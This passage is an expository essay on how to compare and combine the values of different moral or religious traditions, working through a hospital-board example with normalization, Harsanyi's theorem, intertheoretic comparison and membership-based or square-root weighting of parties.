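# Comparing how much different belief systems care about an issue before combining their values

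## Why the values of different traditions cannot simply be added up

An institution that serves people of several cultures, religions or moral traditions often has to make one decision for all of them. For example, a hospital has one kitchen, a school has one calendar, and a company that trains a language model may offer the same model to everyone. One way to decide is to score how much better or worse each option would be by each tradition's standards, add the scores and choose the option with the highest total. Unlike counting votes, this method can let a grave matter for one tradition outweigh a small nuisance for two others. But the scores can be added only if they share a common unit, and the traditions' values alone do not provide one. Economists and philosophers have long argued about where such a unit could come from, and some hold that none exists.

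A *party* is any person, community or whole belief system whose values are counted as a single unit in the sum. Its *stakes* are how much better or worse one outcome is than another by the party's own standards. Its *utility function* is a set of numbers that represents how it values the options. "Utility" does not imply pleasure here. A tradition has no sensations, but one can still ask how important a burial is in its teachings.

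### A hospital and three communities

Suppose a hospital serves three communities, A, B and C, and its board must vote on three new rules. Rule X would require the hospital to release every body within a few hours of death. Rule Y would make the kitchen meat-free. Rule Z would open a prayer room. The board votes on each rule separately, so it may adopt any, all or none of them.

Community A buries its dead before the next sunset, so it cares a great deal about X. It is indifferent to Y and Z because its members bring their own food and pray elsewhere. Community B abstains from meat, would like the prayer room, and would rather not have bodies moved quickly. Community C also wants the prayer room, but it feeds the sick meat broth and keeps a long vigil beside the dead, which X would cut short. Each community records what it would gain or lose from each rule on its own scale, where zero means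 leaving things as they are.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: faster release of the dead | +5 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Y: meat-free kitchen | 0 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Z: prayer room | 0 | +3 | +3 | +6 |

A board that adds the raw numbers rejects X and adopts Y and Z. If community A expresses the same conviction about X as +10 instead of +5, the total for X becomes +4 and the board adopts it. Any figure above +6 would have the same result, so A needs to inflate its figure by only a little over a fifth.

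Rule Y's result is just as fragile. If C had made all its numbers 50% larger (−6, −4.5, +4.5), Y's total would be −0.5 and the rule would fail. Only the prayer room's result is safe. Two communities want it and nobody objects, so stretching anyone's scale cannot make its total negative. The choice of unit matters when the communities disagree, which is also when the board needs the sum.

### What the numbers mean

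The values of different traditions cannot simply be added up because of the kind of scale they are measured on. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens coined the usual names for the kinds of scale in the early 1940s. Velleman and Wilkinson recount this history in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* and object to the way statisticians use the names, but using them here does no harm. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define each kind of scale by the changes one can make to the numbers without changing what they represent.

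An *ordinal scale*, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, records only order. Community B ranks Y first, then Z, then no change, then X. The numbers 4, 3, 0 and −2 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 3, 0 and −1, because any strictly increasing transformation preserves the order. If B's values were only a ranking, its column in the table could hold any numbers in the same order.

An *interval scale* also gives meaning to ratios of differences. Temperature in Celsius is the standard case: a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 15, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On this reading it is a real feature of B's values that it would gain twice as much from Y as it would lose from X. One may replace a utility function $u$ by

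$$u' = k\,u + c, \qquad k > 0$$

and $u'$ represents the same values as $u$ did. A *ratio scale*, such as length or temperature in Kelvin, has a natural zero as well, so that only the multiplier $k$ remains free.

The constant $c$ does not affect the gains being summed. If A had scored the present state of affairs at 100 and rule X at 105, the gain would still be 5. The problem is the multiplier $k$. It leaves the party's own preferences unchanged, since $k\,u(x)$ is greater than $k\,u(y)$ whenever $u(x)$ is greater than $u(y)$, but it multiplies the party's contribution to the total by $k$. A ratio scale does not solve this problem, because it also leaves $k$ free. Adding a length in metres to another in feet gives a meaningless total, even though both scales have a true zero.

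The values of different traditions cannot simply be added up because they lack what MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability, a basis for saying how many times larger the difference between two options is for one party than for another. A sum requires nothing more than this, so nobody needs to know whether community A is better off overall than community B. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between comparing differences and comparing levels. As Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, utilitarianism, which maximizes the sum of utilities, requires only comparisons of differences, whereas a rule that favours the worst-off, such as John Rawls's maximin principle, requires comparisons of levels.

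A party's choices can show how its stakes compare with each other, but not how they compare with another party's. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a party ranks gambles consistently, its rankings fix an interval scale for that party. If B is indifferent between getting Z for certain and a three-in-four chance of getting Y (with no change otherwise), then its gain from Z is three quarters of its gain from Y, which is why the table gives them 3 and 4. Community A cares only about rule X, so it prefers whichever gamble gives X the better chance, and it would do so if its table entry were 5, 10 or 5,000. Its choices among these rules, risky or otherwise, therefore cannot distinguish between the three figures.

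### Weight and scale

A board that wants to add the columns therefore has to settle the units first. The general formula for the score of an option $x$ is

$$\text{Score}(x) = \sum_i w_i \,\frac{u_i(x)}{s_i}$$

where $u_i(x)$ is what party $i$ would gain from $x$ on its own scale, $s_i$ is the *scale*, meaning the number of that party's units that make up one common unit, and $w_i$ is the *weight*, meaning how much the party is to count. Raw addition is the special case in which every $w_i$ and every $s_i$ equals 1. The board that added up the table had thus already made both choices, probably without noticing.

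If A rewrites its +5 as +10 and the board knows that only the label has changed, the board can set A's scale to 2, which returns rule X's total to −1. *Normalization* is a general method for choosing the scales. It stretches or shrinks each party's utilities until some statistic, such as the gap between the best and worst options, is the same for every party.

Weight and scale are separate decisions, but people easily confuse them because only the ratio $w_i/s_i$ affects the score. Doubling A's weight or halving A's scale would lift X to +4, but the reasons for each are unrelated. The board might double A's weight because A has twice as many members as B or C. It might halve A's scale because A's elders write 5 where the others would write 10. Only the weight should change if half of A's members move away, and only the scale if the hospital reprints the questionnaire with twice as many points.

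Confusing a community's weight with the scale of its figures can lead to two mistakes. A board may add the raw figures and believe it has treated all communities equally, when the community that uses the widest numerical scale has the most influence. Or it may enlarge A's figures because A is populous, then multiply by population as well, counting the same members twice.

### From Robbins to moral uncertainty

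Economists were the first to face this problem, when comparing individuals. In the early twentieth century, many of them defended taxing the rich to help the poor on the grounds of diminishing marginal utility: the more income people have, the less an extra pound is worth to them, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises the total. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that this law describes how one person values successive pounds, not how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Observers who disagree about what somebody prefers can ask him or watch him choose, but no observation would settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilization who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We might be outraged,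 he wrote, but "we could not refute him". The visitor's factor of ten corresponds to the multiplier $k$ in the hospital table.

William Stanley Jevons had raised the same doubt in 1871. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, records that many reviewers in the 1930s were hostile to Robbins's objections, but the profession moved toward his position. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks launched a "new welfare economics" that did without comparisons between people. Robbins himself had not asked economists to stop making them. In a 1938 article quoted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he wrote that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction, which he continued to make, comes from outside economics and that "its justification is more ethical than scientific".

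Harsanyi took a different route back to the sum. The naive picture of welfare as a total of intuitively measurable utilities had not survived criticism, conceded Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and he set out to rebuild it from weaker assumptions. His aggregation theorem, in the version that Greaves gives in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concerns lotteries over outcomes and has three premises:

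- Each party's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so that the party ranks them by their probability-weighted average utility.
- The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
- The overall ranking follows the parties wherever they agree. If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if some party also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall.

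From these premises it follows that some weighted sum reproduces the overall ranking:

$$U(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x), \qquad a_i > 0$$

A board that accepts the premises cannot multiply utilities together or look only at the worst-off party. It can still choose the coefficients $a_i$, which are the ratios $w_i/s_i$ in the notation above. For rule X the score is $5a_A - 2a_B - 4a_C$. A board with equal coefficients rejects the rule, and one that doubles $a_A$ adopts it, though both satisfy every premise.

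Harsanyi believed that he had justified plain utilitarianism, in which everyone counts the same. Greaves defends him on other points but agrees with his critics that his theorem yields at most a weighted version. One can write the result without coefficients only by choosing units for each party's utility function that already include them.

The third premise is also open to challenge. Greaves reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that individuals have the final say about their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. Traditions hold factual beliefs as well as values. If community C opposes the meat-free kitchen because it believes that patients without broth recover more slowly, part of its −3 rests on a medical claim that doctors could check.

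Harsanyi disagreed with Robbins about whether comparisons between people mean anything, and thought that philosophers had exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary goods and misfortunes. An observer who estimates someone else's utility may well be wrong, especially about people from a very different culture, but a mistaken estimate still has a meaning. He was less sure about cultural activities. He admitted that he might have no way of telling whether admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art, which did nothing for him, enjoyed it deeply or deceived themselves. He took comfort in thinking that very few moral and political decisions depend on such cases, but all of the hospital board's decisions do.

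The problem came up again in philosophy, with moral theories in place of people. Someone who is unsure which theory is right can assign each a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The credences serve as weights, but there is still no common scale for comparing choiceworthiness across theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call the two problems formally analogous. In their example, halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong according to average utilitarianism, while failing to do so is wrong according to total utilitarianism, and neither theory provides a way to tell which wrong is greater.

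Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that the best option in a situation should count as equally right on every theory and the worst as equally wrong, which amounts to a rule for choosing $s_i$. Other philosophers, including James Hudson and Edward Gracely, have concluded that comparisons between theories are never possible. When MacAskill and colleagues published their book in 2020, they counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the subject at length, though Catholic theologians had debated similar questions centuries before.

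The two versions of the problem differ in a way that matters for traditions. Robbins's difficulty was that nobody can look into another person's mind, whereas a moral theory has no mind to look into. The hospital's communities are somewhere in between. The board could interview the families in community A and learn how much a delayed burial distresses them, but it would still have to ask whether that distress is the right measure of how much the burial matters according to their tradition.

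## Deciding what the comparison is meant to establish

Suppose the hospital board adds the three columns as they stand, so that a point from community A counts as much as a point from B or C. Board members could defend this for different reasons. One might claim that a point represents the same stake in each community. Another might grant that A has more at stake than its figures suggest, but argue for keeping A on the same scale so that A does not decide everything. A third might believe that there is no true ratio between the communities' stakes, but that the hospital still needs some figure.

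In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish these three aims and illustrate each with a comparison between people. Someone might claim as fact that the distance between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everybody. Someone else might accept that a "utility monster" really has preferences so strong that simply adding up everyone's would give him nearly everything, but scale his down for the sake of the others. In range voting, where voters score every option between fixed limits and the highest total wins, people can use the scores to reach an agreement without believing that a ten reflects the same strength of preference for every voter. The three aims can be called measurement, fairness and usability.

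The aim determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a psychologist shows after the vote that the families of A suffer twice as much from a late burial as the board had assumed. If the board was measuring distress, it has to double A's column, which reverses the vote on rule X. If it wanted a fair scale, it may accept the finding and leave the column unchanged. It would have more reason to worry if A kept losing votes on the matters it cared about while B kept winning. If the board only wanted a usable scale, there was no true ratio to get wrong. It could still have built the scale badly, for instance if the results changed when the hospital reprinted the questionnaire with more points, or if a series of votes left all three communities worse off than another series would have.

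### Measuring people's stakes

Measurement is the most ambitious aim, and Harsanyi thought it achievable for people. His method relies on *extended preferences*. An ordinary preference ranks situations, whereas an extended preference ranks pairs of a person and a situation. An observer might compare being a daughter from A, with her upbringing and beliefs, whose father lies unburied for two days, with being a son from C, with his upbringing and beliefs, whose vigil a porter cuts short. If the observer also ranks gambles over such pairs, the method of von Neumann and Morgenstern yields a single interval scale on which both people appear, so their gains and losses share a unit. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree, because he thought that the same psychological laws turn upbringing and circumstances into preferences in everyone. In symbols,

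$$U_j(y) = V(r_j,\, y)$$

where $r_j$ stands for whatever made person $j$ the way he or she is, and $V$ is the same function for everybody.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks who is supposed to hold these preferences. A bystander's wish to be the son has no bearing on which of the two is worse off. People may want to be someone for reasons unrelated to how well off she is, such as her nobility. And an observer who prefers the son's position because she judges him better off has already made the comparison, so the comparison cannot be based on her preference.

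Hausman thinks psychological laws do not help either. We know roughly how an upbringing produces a preference, but to compare a daughter's horror of late burial with a son's attachment to the vigil, we would need laws connecting people's preferences and the state of the world to a common measure of satisfaction. He sees no evidence that could establish such laws. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, adds that the method assumes perfect sympathy with other people, when the original difficulty was knowing what goes on in their minds.

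If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, Hausman continues, only one method of comparison is left. The *zero-one rule* puts the bottom of each person's ranking at 0 and the top at 1:

$$v_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - u_i(\text{worst})}{u_i(\text{best}) - u_i(\text{worst})}$$

Most defenders of the rule recommend it as fair, but Hausman's argument doesn't rely on fairness. On the view he examines, utility is only a place in a ranking. If two people both have what they rank lowest, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less utility than the other. Anyone who insists that one of them is worse off must be thinking of something else, such as pain. Hausman also imagines that Jill's ranking changes until it is identical to Ira's, while her welfare stays the same. If the bottom of her ranking used to be lower than the bottom of his, it must have risen, which contradicts the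 assumption that her welfare didn't change.

The ranking covers everything the person has ever conceived, not just the options on the agenda. Hausman conceded the odd result that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because their ordinary lives lie further below the top. The rule also requires an interval scale with a definite top and bottom, which few people's preferences approximate. He thought the rule ethically implausible as a way to compare lives, and concluded that well-being cannot consist in the satisfaction of preferences.

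Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, holds that the arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that requiring comparisons to be ethically acceptable would also undermine other plausible accounts of well-being. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that other formulas exist, such as one that equalizes the variance of everyone's utilities. But anyone who uses a formula that places one person's highest utility above another's still needs some reason to think that the first person's complete satisfaction is greater than the second's.

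Sevilla accepts that a theory based only on choices leads to the zero-one rule, but rejects the theory. Suppose John and another man each have what they would always choose, but John is depressed and the other man is happy. The zero-one rule treats them as equally well off, and being able to read both their minds would not change that. Sevilla concludes that well-being depends on how people value their lives, and argues that the correspondence between these attitudes and brain states could make the attitudes comparable between people.

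### What carries over to a tradition

Brain states could at most reveal how strongly a tradition's adherents feel, because the tradition itself has no brain. Extended preferences have the same limit, because an observer can try to imagine being a daughter from A but cannot imagine being A's burial law. Even if either method worked, it would measure only distress, which can be a poor guide to the teaching. A lapsed member may feel nothing about a breach that is grave under the teaching, and a devout member may be heartbroken over a custom that is optional under it.

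The zero-one rule is easier to transfer because it requires only a ranking with a top and a bottom, not feelings. But it is less persuasive for traditions than for people. If one tradition's teaching concerns only diet and another's also covers killing, marriage and the burial of the dead, the rule sets the same distance between perfect observance and complete violation for both, even though the second teaching covers more. The rule also shrinks the everyday concerns of any tradition whose worst outcome is damnation, because a late burial then takes up very little of the range between the best and worst outcomes.

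The board can therefore compare how much adherents care about an issue, which is a question of psychology, or how much importance their traditions' teachings give it. Moral philosophers have debated the second kind of comparison at length, but between moral theories rather than traditions.

### Comparing the teachings themselves

John Broome thinks moral theories are almost never comparable because they count value in different units. Total utilitarianism counts wellbeing and average utilitarianism counts wellbeing per person, and he likens averaging the two to averaging a distance with a speed. Edward Gracely argues that theories can't be compared because there is no scale of wrongness outside the ranking each theory provides. James Hudson imagined someone unsure whether pleasure or self-realization is the only good. She is sure that one of them is worthless, so she cannot believe in a common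 measure for both. Hudson's argument applies less well to a hospital board, which need not assume that only one community is right.

Gracely, and later Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, advise a person who is unsure which theory is right to act on the one she finds most probable, a policy called My Favourite Theory. If weights reflect membership, the board's nearest equivalent is to follow the largest community in everything, which would defeat the purpose of serving all three.

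Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, grants that some theories may be incomparable but denies that all of them are. In his main example, Clara is certain that pleasure is good and unsure whether beauty is good as well. One theory she considers counts only pleasure, and the other counts both at a fixed rate of exchange. Since she has no doubts about the value of pleasure, a unit of pleasure can serve as the common unit. If $p$ is her credence in the pleasure-only theory, the expected value of an option $O$ is

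$$EV(O) = \text{pleasure}(O) + (1-p)\,\text{beauty}(O)$$

where one unit of beauty is the amount worth one unit of pleasure according to the second theory.

The hospital's kitchen rule suits this treatment because it divides only B and C. Suppose both communities teach that the pain of the sick is an evil, for the same reason and to the same degree. The board asks each to score another proposal, a night nurse for the charity ward, whose only effect would be to relieve pain. B gives it +2 and C gives it +1. If the relief matters equally by both standards, one of C's points is worth two of B's. C's objection to the meat-free kitchen then counts as −6 in B's units, against B's +4. The total falls from +1 to −2, so the board should reject a rule it would have adopted on the raw scores.

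Partial agreement between theories can also help us compare them. Tarsney compares utilitarianism with a theory that gives double weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing. The doubling might reflect an additional value, such as fairness, or a discount on everyone else's claims. If the theory leaves this open, the interests of the badly off count between one and two times as much as they do under utilitarianism.

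Suppose B's teaching gives double weight to the poor in this way, and the night nurse would look after poor patients. If the doubling reflects a discount on everyone else's pain, the nurse's work matters equally by B's and C's standards, and the kitchen rule still totals −2. If it reflects an extra duty to the poor, her work matters twice as much by B's standards as by C's, one of C's points is worth only one of B's, and the total returns to +1. The board has no way to decide between these readings, so it cannot settle the kitchen rule this way. It can still approve the prayer room, which both communities want.

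The release of the dead is harder. Members of A and C would all say that they honour the dead, but they share little more than that phrase, so the board cannot build a common unit on it. A's members mean returning the body to the earth before sunset, while C's mean keeping a dead relative company, and each practice interferes with the other. Tarsney warns that even two theories that value the same thing may value it to different degrees, for example if one treats it as good whatever anyone thinks and the other treats it as good only because people care about it. On the original figures, rule X passes if one of A's points is worth more than 1.2 of the others', but the board cannot tell from the three teachings whether it is.

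Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, explains such cases by contrasting two people who are unsure whether they may eat fish. The first is torn between the moral theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had left a numerical function to maximize, he would have no reason to think that the two functions used the same unit. The second has conflicting intuitions of her own, and her two views share a unit because she constructed both. Avoiding the fish scores −1 on either view, since her disappointment would be the same, while eating it scores +1 if animal suffering is negligible and −6 if it is not. With equal credence in each view, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it −2.5.

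A board that collects statements from three groups of elders is in the man's position. A chaplain who grew up between A and C might be in the woman's position, but the exchange rate she arrived at would be her own, and the elders of A would not have to accept it.

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, bases comparisons on the norms of reasonable belief. On this view, a comparison is correct if ideally reasonable deliberation would lead to it, so there need not be an independent fact about relative stakes. Plausible norms include preferring simpler sets of beliefs and not changing one's mind without a reason. These norms explain why Clara's unit seems right. Someone who has always valued pleasure and begins to take beauty seriously has no reason to revise her estimate of pleasure. The norms may also apply to theories with little in common.

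The drawback is that the correct comparison depends on a person's earlier beliefs, so it can differ between people. That may be acceptable when Clara is deciding for herself. But on a hospital board, a member from A and a member from C could both deliberate perfectly and arrive at different exchange rates for rule X.

Complete scepticism is nevertheless hard to maintain in extreme cases. Tarsney describes someone who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley to save another innocent person's life and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. The wrongness of the killing according to Kantianism seems greater than the value of preventing the damage to the car according to utilitarianism. Such judgements support some comparisons, but they are far too coarse for the board to work out whether one of A's points is worth 1.1 or 1.3 of C's. Tarsney also argues that being unable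 to compare in some cases is no reason to give up comparing in others. The board could use a shared judgement for the kitchen and pursue fairness or usability when it decides about the dead.

### The dispute over equal say

A comparison meant to be fair or usable must be judged by a standard other than accuracy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose *equal say*, the principle that parties of equal weight should have equal influence over the decisions as a whole. They state this principle in several mathematical forms, which lead to different formulas.

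They argue for it on the grounds that a seemingly harmless choice of unit can let one theory settle almost every decision, even when the unit makes the theories agree about some case. For example, total and average wellbeing are the same number in a world with one inhabitant, so someone might treat total and average utilitarianism as agreeing there. On that scale, making each of eight billion people one unit better off is worth 1 according to average utilitarianism and eight billion according to total utilitarianism. Even if she thought average utilitarianism much more likely, she would follow total utilitarianism in nearly every decision about population. If she instead treated the theories as agreeing about worlds with $10^{100}$ inhabitants, average utilitarianism would dominate.

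A community can also dominate a raw sum by reporting larger numbers, whether sincerely or strategically. Giving each community equal total influence removes this advantage while still letting it care more about some issues than others. A is indifferent to the kitchen and the prayer room, so it can put all its influence into the burial rule, while B and C spread theirs over all three rules.

The main objection is that more may be at stake according to some views than others. Suppose the best of Clara's options beats the worst by 10 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty. The gap between them is 10 according to the pleasure-only theory and 20 according to the theory that also values beauty. To make the gaps equal, she would have to halve every figure in the second theory, so that pleasure would count for half as much if beauty mattered too. But that contradicts her certainty about the value of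 pleasure.

Fairness does not seem to justify the distortion, because a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Someone who neglects Kantianism may have underestimated how likely it is to be true, but she has not treated it unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, the calculation should presumably reflect that. The three authors disagree about whether equal say bears at all on how theories really compare, but they consider it a promising guide for the other two aims.

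This objection is strong when one person is weighing theories, but much weaker when the parties are living communities. If the board's method lets B and C win nearly every vote, the people of A have to live under the others' rules for years and bury their own parents late. Unlike a theory such as average utilitarianism, they can complain of unfair treatment. The decisions also have different purposes. Clara wants to act on the true theory, so if she knew a theory was false, she would lose nothing by ignoring it. The board needs rules for people who will go on disagreeing, and it isn't trying to find out whether A's burial law is true. Each community can reasonably ask that its influence not depend on who writes down the largest numbers.

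But fairness to people can also count against equal say. Imagine a fourth community that would mildly prefer quieter corridors and cares about nothing else the hospital does. Strict equal say would give that preference as much influence as A's concern for its dead, and the people of A could fairly object. So good evidence about what people stand to lose is a reason to depart from equal say, at least when that evidence isn't the communities' own figures. Community size matters too. If A has ten times as many members as B, equal influence for the two communities gives each member of B ten times as much influence as each member of A.

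## Choosing the parties and their weights

Whether giving A and B equal influence is fair to their members depends on who counts as a party. The hospital board treated three communities as the parties, but it could have counted each patient instead, or each of the teachings that the patients follow. This choice changes what it means to say that a tradition "cares a great deal" about something, and who is entitled to say it.

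### People, communities and doctrines

If the parties are individual people, "A cares a great deal about rule X" means that many people in A would each lose a great deal from a late burial, by their own standards. Each person speaks for herself, so nobody has to represent the tradition. But the board then has to make thousands of scales comparable instead of three.

If the party is the community, the claim refers to a position that A reached through its own procedures, such as a members' vote or a council of elders. The people entitled to speak for A are those its members accept as spokesmen. The board should still ask how they got that authority, because a council may leave out women, the young or dissenters, who will also be affected by the result.

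If the party is a doctrine, the claim means that a late burial is a grave breach according to A's teaching, however many people follow it and whatever they feel. Speaking for the doctrine then requires knowledge of the teaching, so an outside scholar of A's law might do it better than most members. But nothing in a burial law determines its weight against a dietary law. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained software agents to act on several moral theories at once, and suggest that the theories' weights could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. These sources can produce very different weights, since a doctrine with few followers may be true. A public hospital could hardly announce that A's law has a 30% chance of being true, so in practice it would have to weight the doctrines by their number of followers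 or equally.

A hospital that can ask its patients has good reason to start with individuals, because they bear the consequences. It also needs to hear from communities when a rule affects something their members do together, such as a funeral.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose the board gives each community a weight of 1 and applies variance normalization, which rescales the columns to have equal variance over the eight possible combinations of rules. On rule X, A's +5 becomes +2.00, B's −2 becomes −0.74 and C's −4 becomes −1.37. These sum to −0.11, so the rule narrowly fails. Then A splits into two denominations over a theological dispute unrelated to burial. Both submit A's old figures, and the board gives each a weight of 1. Rule X now passes at +1.89, although nobody's views on the hospital's rules have changed.

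Under other procedures, a split weakens the divided view instead. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view. She follows whichever theory she finds most probable. She then learns that what she called utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, and she gives each 30%. Both recommend what she was already going to do, but the rival is now the most probable single theory, so she has to do the opposite.

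Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend Sophie's policy, propose counting two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they give different prescriptions. For the hospital, this would make A's two denominations a single party if the board were certain that they would agree about every decision it might face. But the test is very strict. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is 98% certain that benefits to the worse-off matter more, but unsure exactly how much more. If her credence is spread evenly over 98 versions of that view, utilitarianism wins with 2%, even when all 98 versions agree about the choice in front of her. Under equal weights, such a strict test would also help any group that splits, because A's denominations could become two parties by disagreeing about one rare case.

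Parties can also gain influence by merging. B and C both oppose X but disagree about the kitchen. Suppose they form one party with a weight of 2 and submit the average of their raw figures: −3 for X, +0.5 for Y and +3 for Z. Averaging cancels most of their disagreement about the kitchen, and normalization then enlarges the remaining figures, so their combined opposition to X grows from −2.11 to −2.81. Gelman, in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds a similar incentive in ordinary voting. People who vote as a bloc gain power, but the average power of all voters falls. In his simple model, the bloc that benefits its members most contains about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 70 people in an electorate of 2,500.

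### Membership, square roots and fixed shares

To address splitting, the board could weight each community by its membership or the square root of its membership, or give each tradition a fixed total that its branches must share. Suppose A has 1,600 members, B has 100 and C has 2,500. The table scales the weights to add up to 3 before any split.

| Weighting | A | B | C | Total for X | Total if A splits in half |
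|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per organization | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 | +1.89 |
| Membership | 1.14 | 0.07 | 1.79 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Square root of membership | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | +0.12 | +1.11 |
| Equal fixed share per tradition | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Membership weights remove the gain from splitting because the two halves of A have the same combined weight as the whole. They also treat members equally. The objection is that small communities lose nearly every disagreement with larger ones. B's meat-free kitchen passes under equal weights but fails by a wide margin under membership weights, and almost any other proposal that C opposed even mildly would fail too. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, consider two groups, one twenty times the size of the other, with nearly complete agreement inside each. If the larger group has more weight,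 it dictates every decision, and they find it very debatable whether that is fairer than equal weights. The board must also decide who is a member. It could count patients, local residents or names on a register, and communities that know the rule have a reason to keep listing lapsed members.

The square-root rule is a compromise with a mathematical argument behind it. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, when governments were designing the United Nations. In his model each group votes yes or no and sends a delegate to vote with its majority. A member affects her delegate's vote only if the others tie. If everyone votes independently, as if by tossing a coin, the chance of a tie among $n$ voters is about

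$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

which is 8% for B's 100 members and 1.6% for C's 2,500. A member of C therefore has a fifth of the influence within her group, and to make up for this C's delegate needs five times the influence of B's, not twenty-five times. The voting weights in the European Union's Treaty of Nice roughly followed this pattern. According to Kurz and colleagues, Germany had 15.9% of the population and 8.2% of the votes in the Council, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.9% of the votes.

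The argument depends on members making up their minds independently. Kurz and colleagues test this assumption in a model where the options lie along a line, such as the number of hours for which the hospital may keep a body. Each delegate takes the position of the group's median member, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. With independent members the square-root rule still holds, for a new reason: the medians of large groups vary less, so their delegates are more often in the middle, where the decision falls. But suppose each member's position is the sum of a personal component with variance $\sigma_G^2$ and a component common to the whole group with variance $\sigma_H^2$. When both are normally distributed, the variance of the group's median is roughly

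$$\frac{\pi\,\sigma_G^2}{2n} + \sigma_H^2$$

and only the personal part shrinks as the group grows. In a large assembly of equally weighted delegates, a group of 2,500 would be decisive five times as often as a group of 100 if its members shared nothing. If the common component has just a tenth of the standard deviation of the personal one, that advantage falls to about 1.6, and the larger group needs about 16 times the weight of the smaller. With a stronger common component, the fair weights approach plain proportionality. A religious community is a poor candidate for independence, since a shared teaching is what makes it a community.

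Real elections do not fit the coin-tossing model either. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it on American and European results and rejected it. They found that the chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly as $1/n$, not $1/\sqrt{n}$, so they consider weights proportional to population "basically fair". Even where the model holds, simple voting weights carry out Penrose's rule accurately only if the assembly has enough constituencies. Machover (2007) suggests 15 or more, and the hospital has three.

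The board also has a simpler reason to reject the rule, because the board adds scores instead of counting delegates' votes. If a community's figure is the average of its $n$ members' figures, a change in one member's figure always moves the average by $1/n$ of that change, whether or not the others tie. Members then have equal influence only if each community's weight is proportional to $n$.

Square-root weights do not even prevent splitting. Two halves of A together have $\sqrt{2}$ times the weight of the whole, which is why the total for X rises to +1.11 in the table. Ecoffet and Lehman give a similar example in which each moral theory receives a voting budget proportional to its credence, and the strength of its vote is the square root of the budget it uses. Utilitarianism, with 60%, outvotes deontology (morality as a set of rules), with 40%, by 0.77 to 0.63. If deontology splits into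 two versions with 20% each, they outvote utilitarianism by 0.89 to 0.77. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give every theory the same budget and multiply its votes by its credence, so that a split makes no difference as long as both versions keep the original preferences.

This weakness affects any rule that gives small groups more weight per member than large ones. A group of 100 would get more total weight by splitting into two groups of 50. A minimum weight meant to protect communities like B has the same problem, because larger communities would gain by dividing until their parts were small enough to qualify. If the board wants to favour small communities without encouraging splits, it has to control who counts as a separate party.

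A fixed share does this. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a similar system, a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence placed in it, so dividing a theory and its credence in two creates no new seats. For the hospital, A's denominations would get half a vote each. But somebody has to decide which groups count as one religion. If A's denominations drift apart until they have no more in common with each other than B and C do, they will ask why they still share one vote, and the board will have to rule on whether they are still one religion. The board also has to choose the size of each share. Equal shares favour the members of small communities, and basing shares on membership brings back membership weights.

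Weighting by membership is therefore the most defensible starting point when the parties stand for people. The board can still protect B without inflating its weight, for instance by providing meat-free meals on request.

### When members disagree

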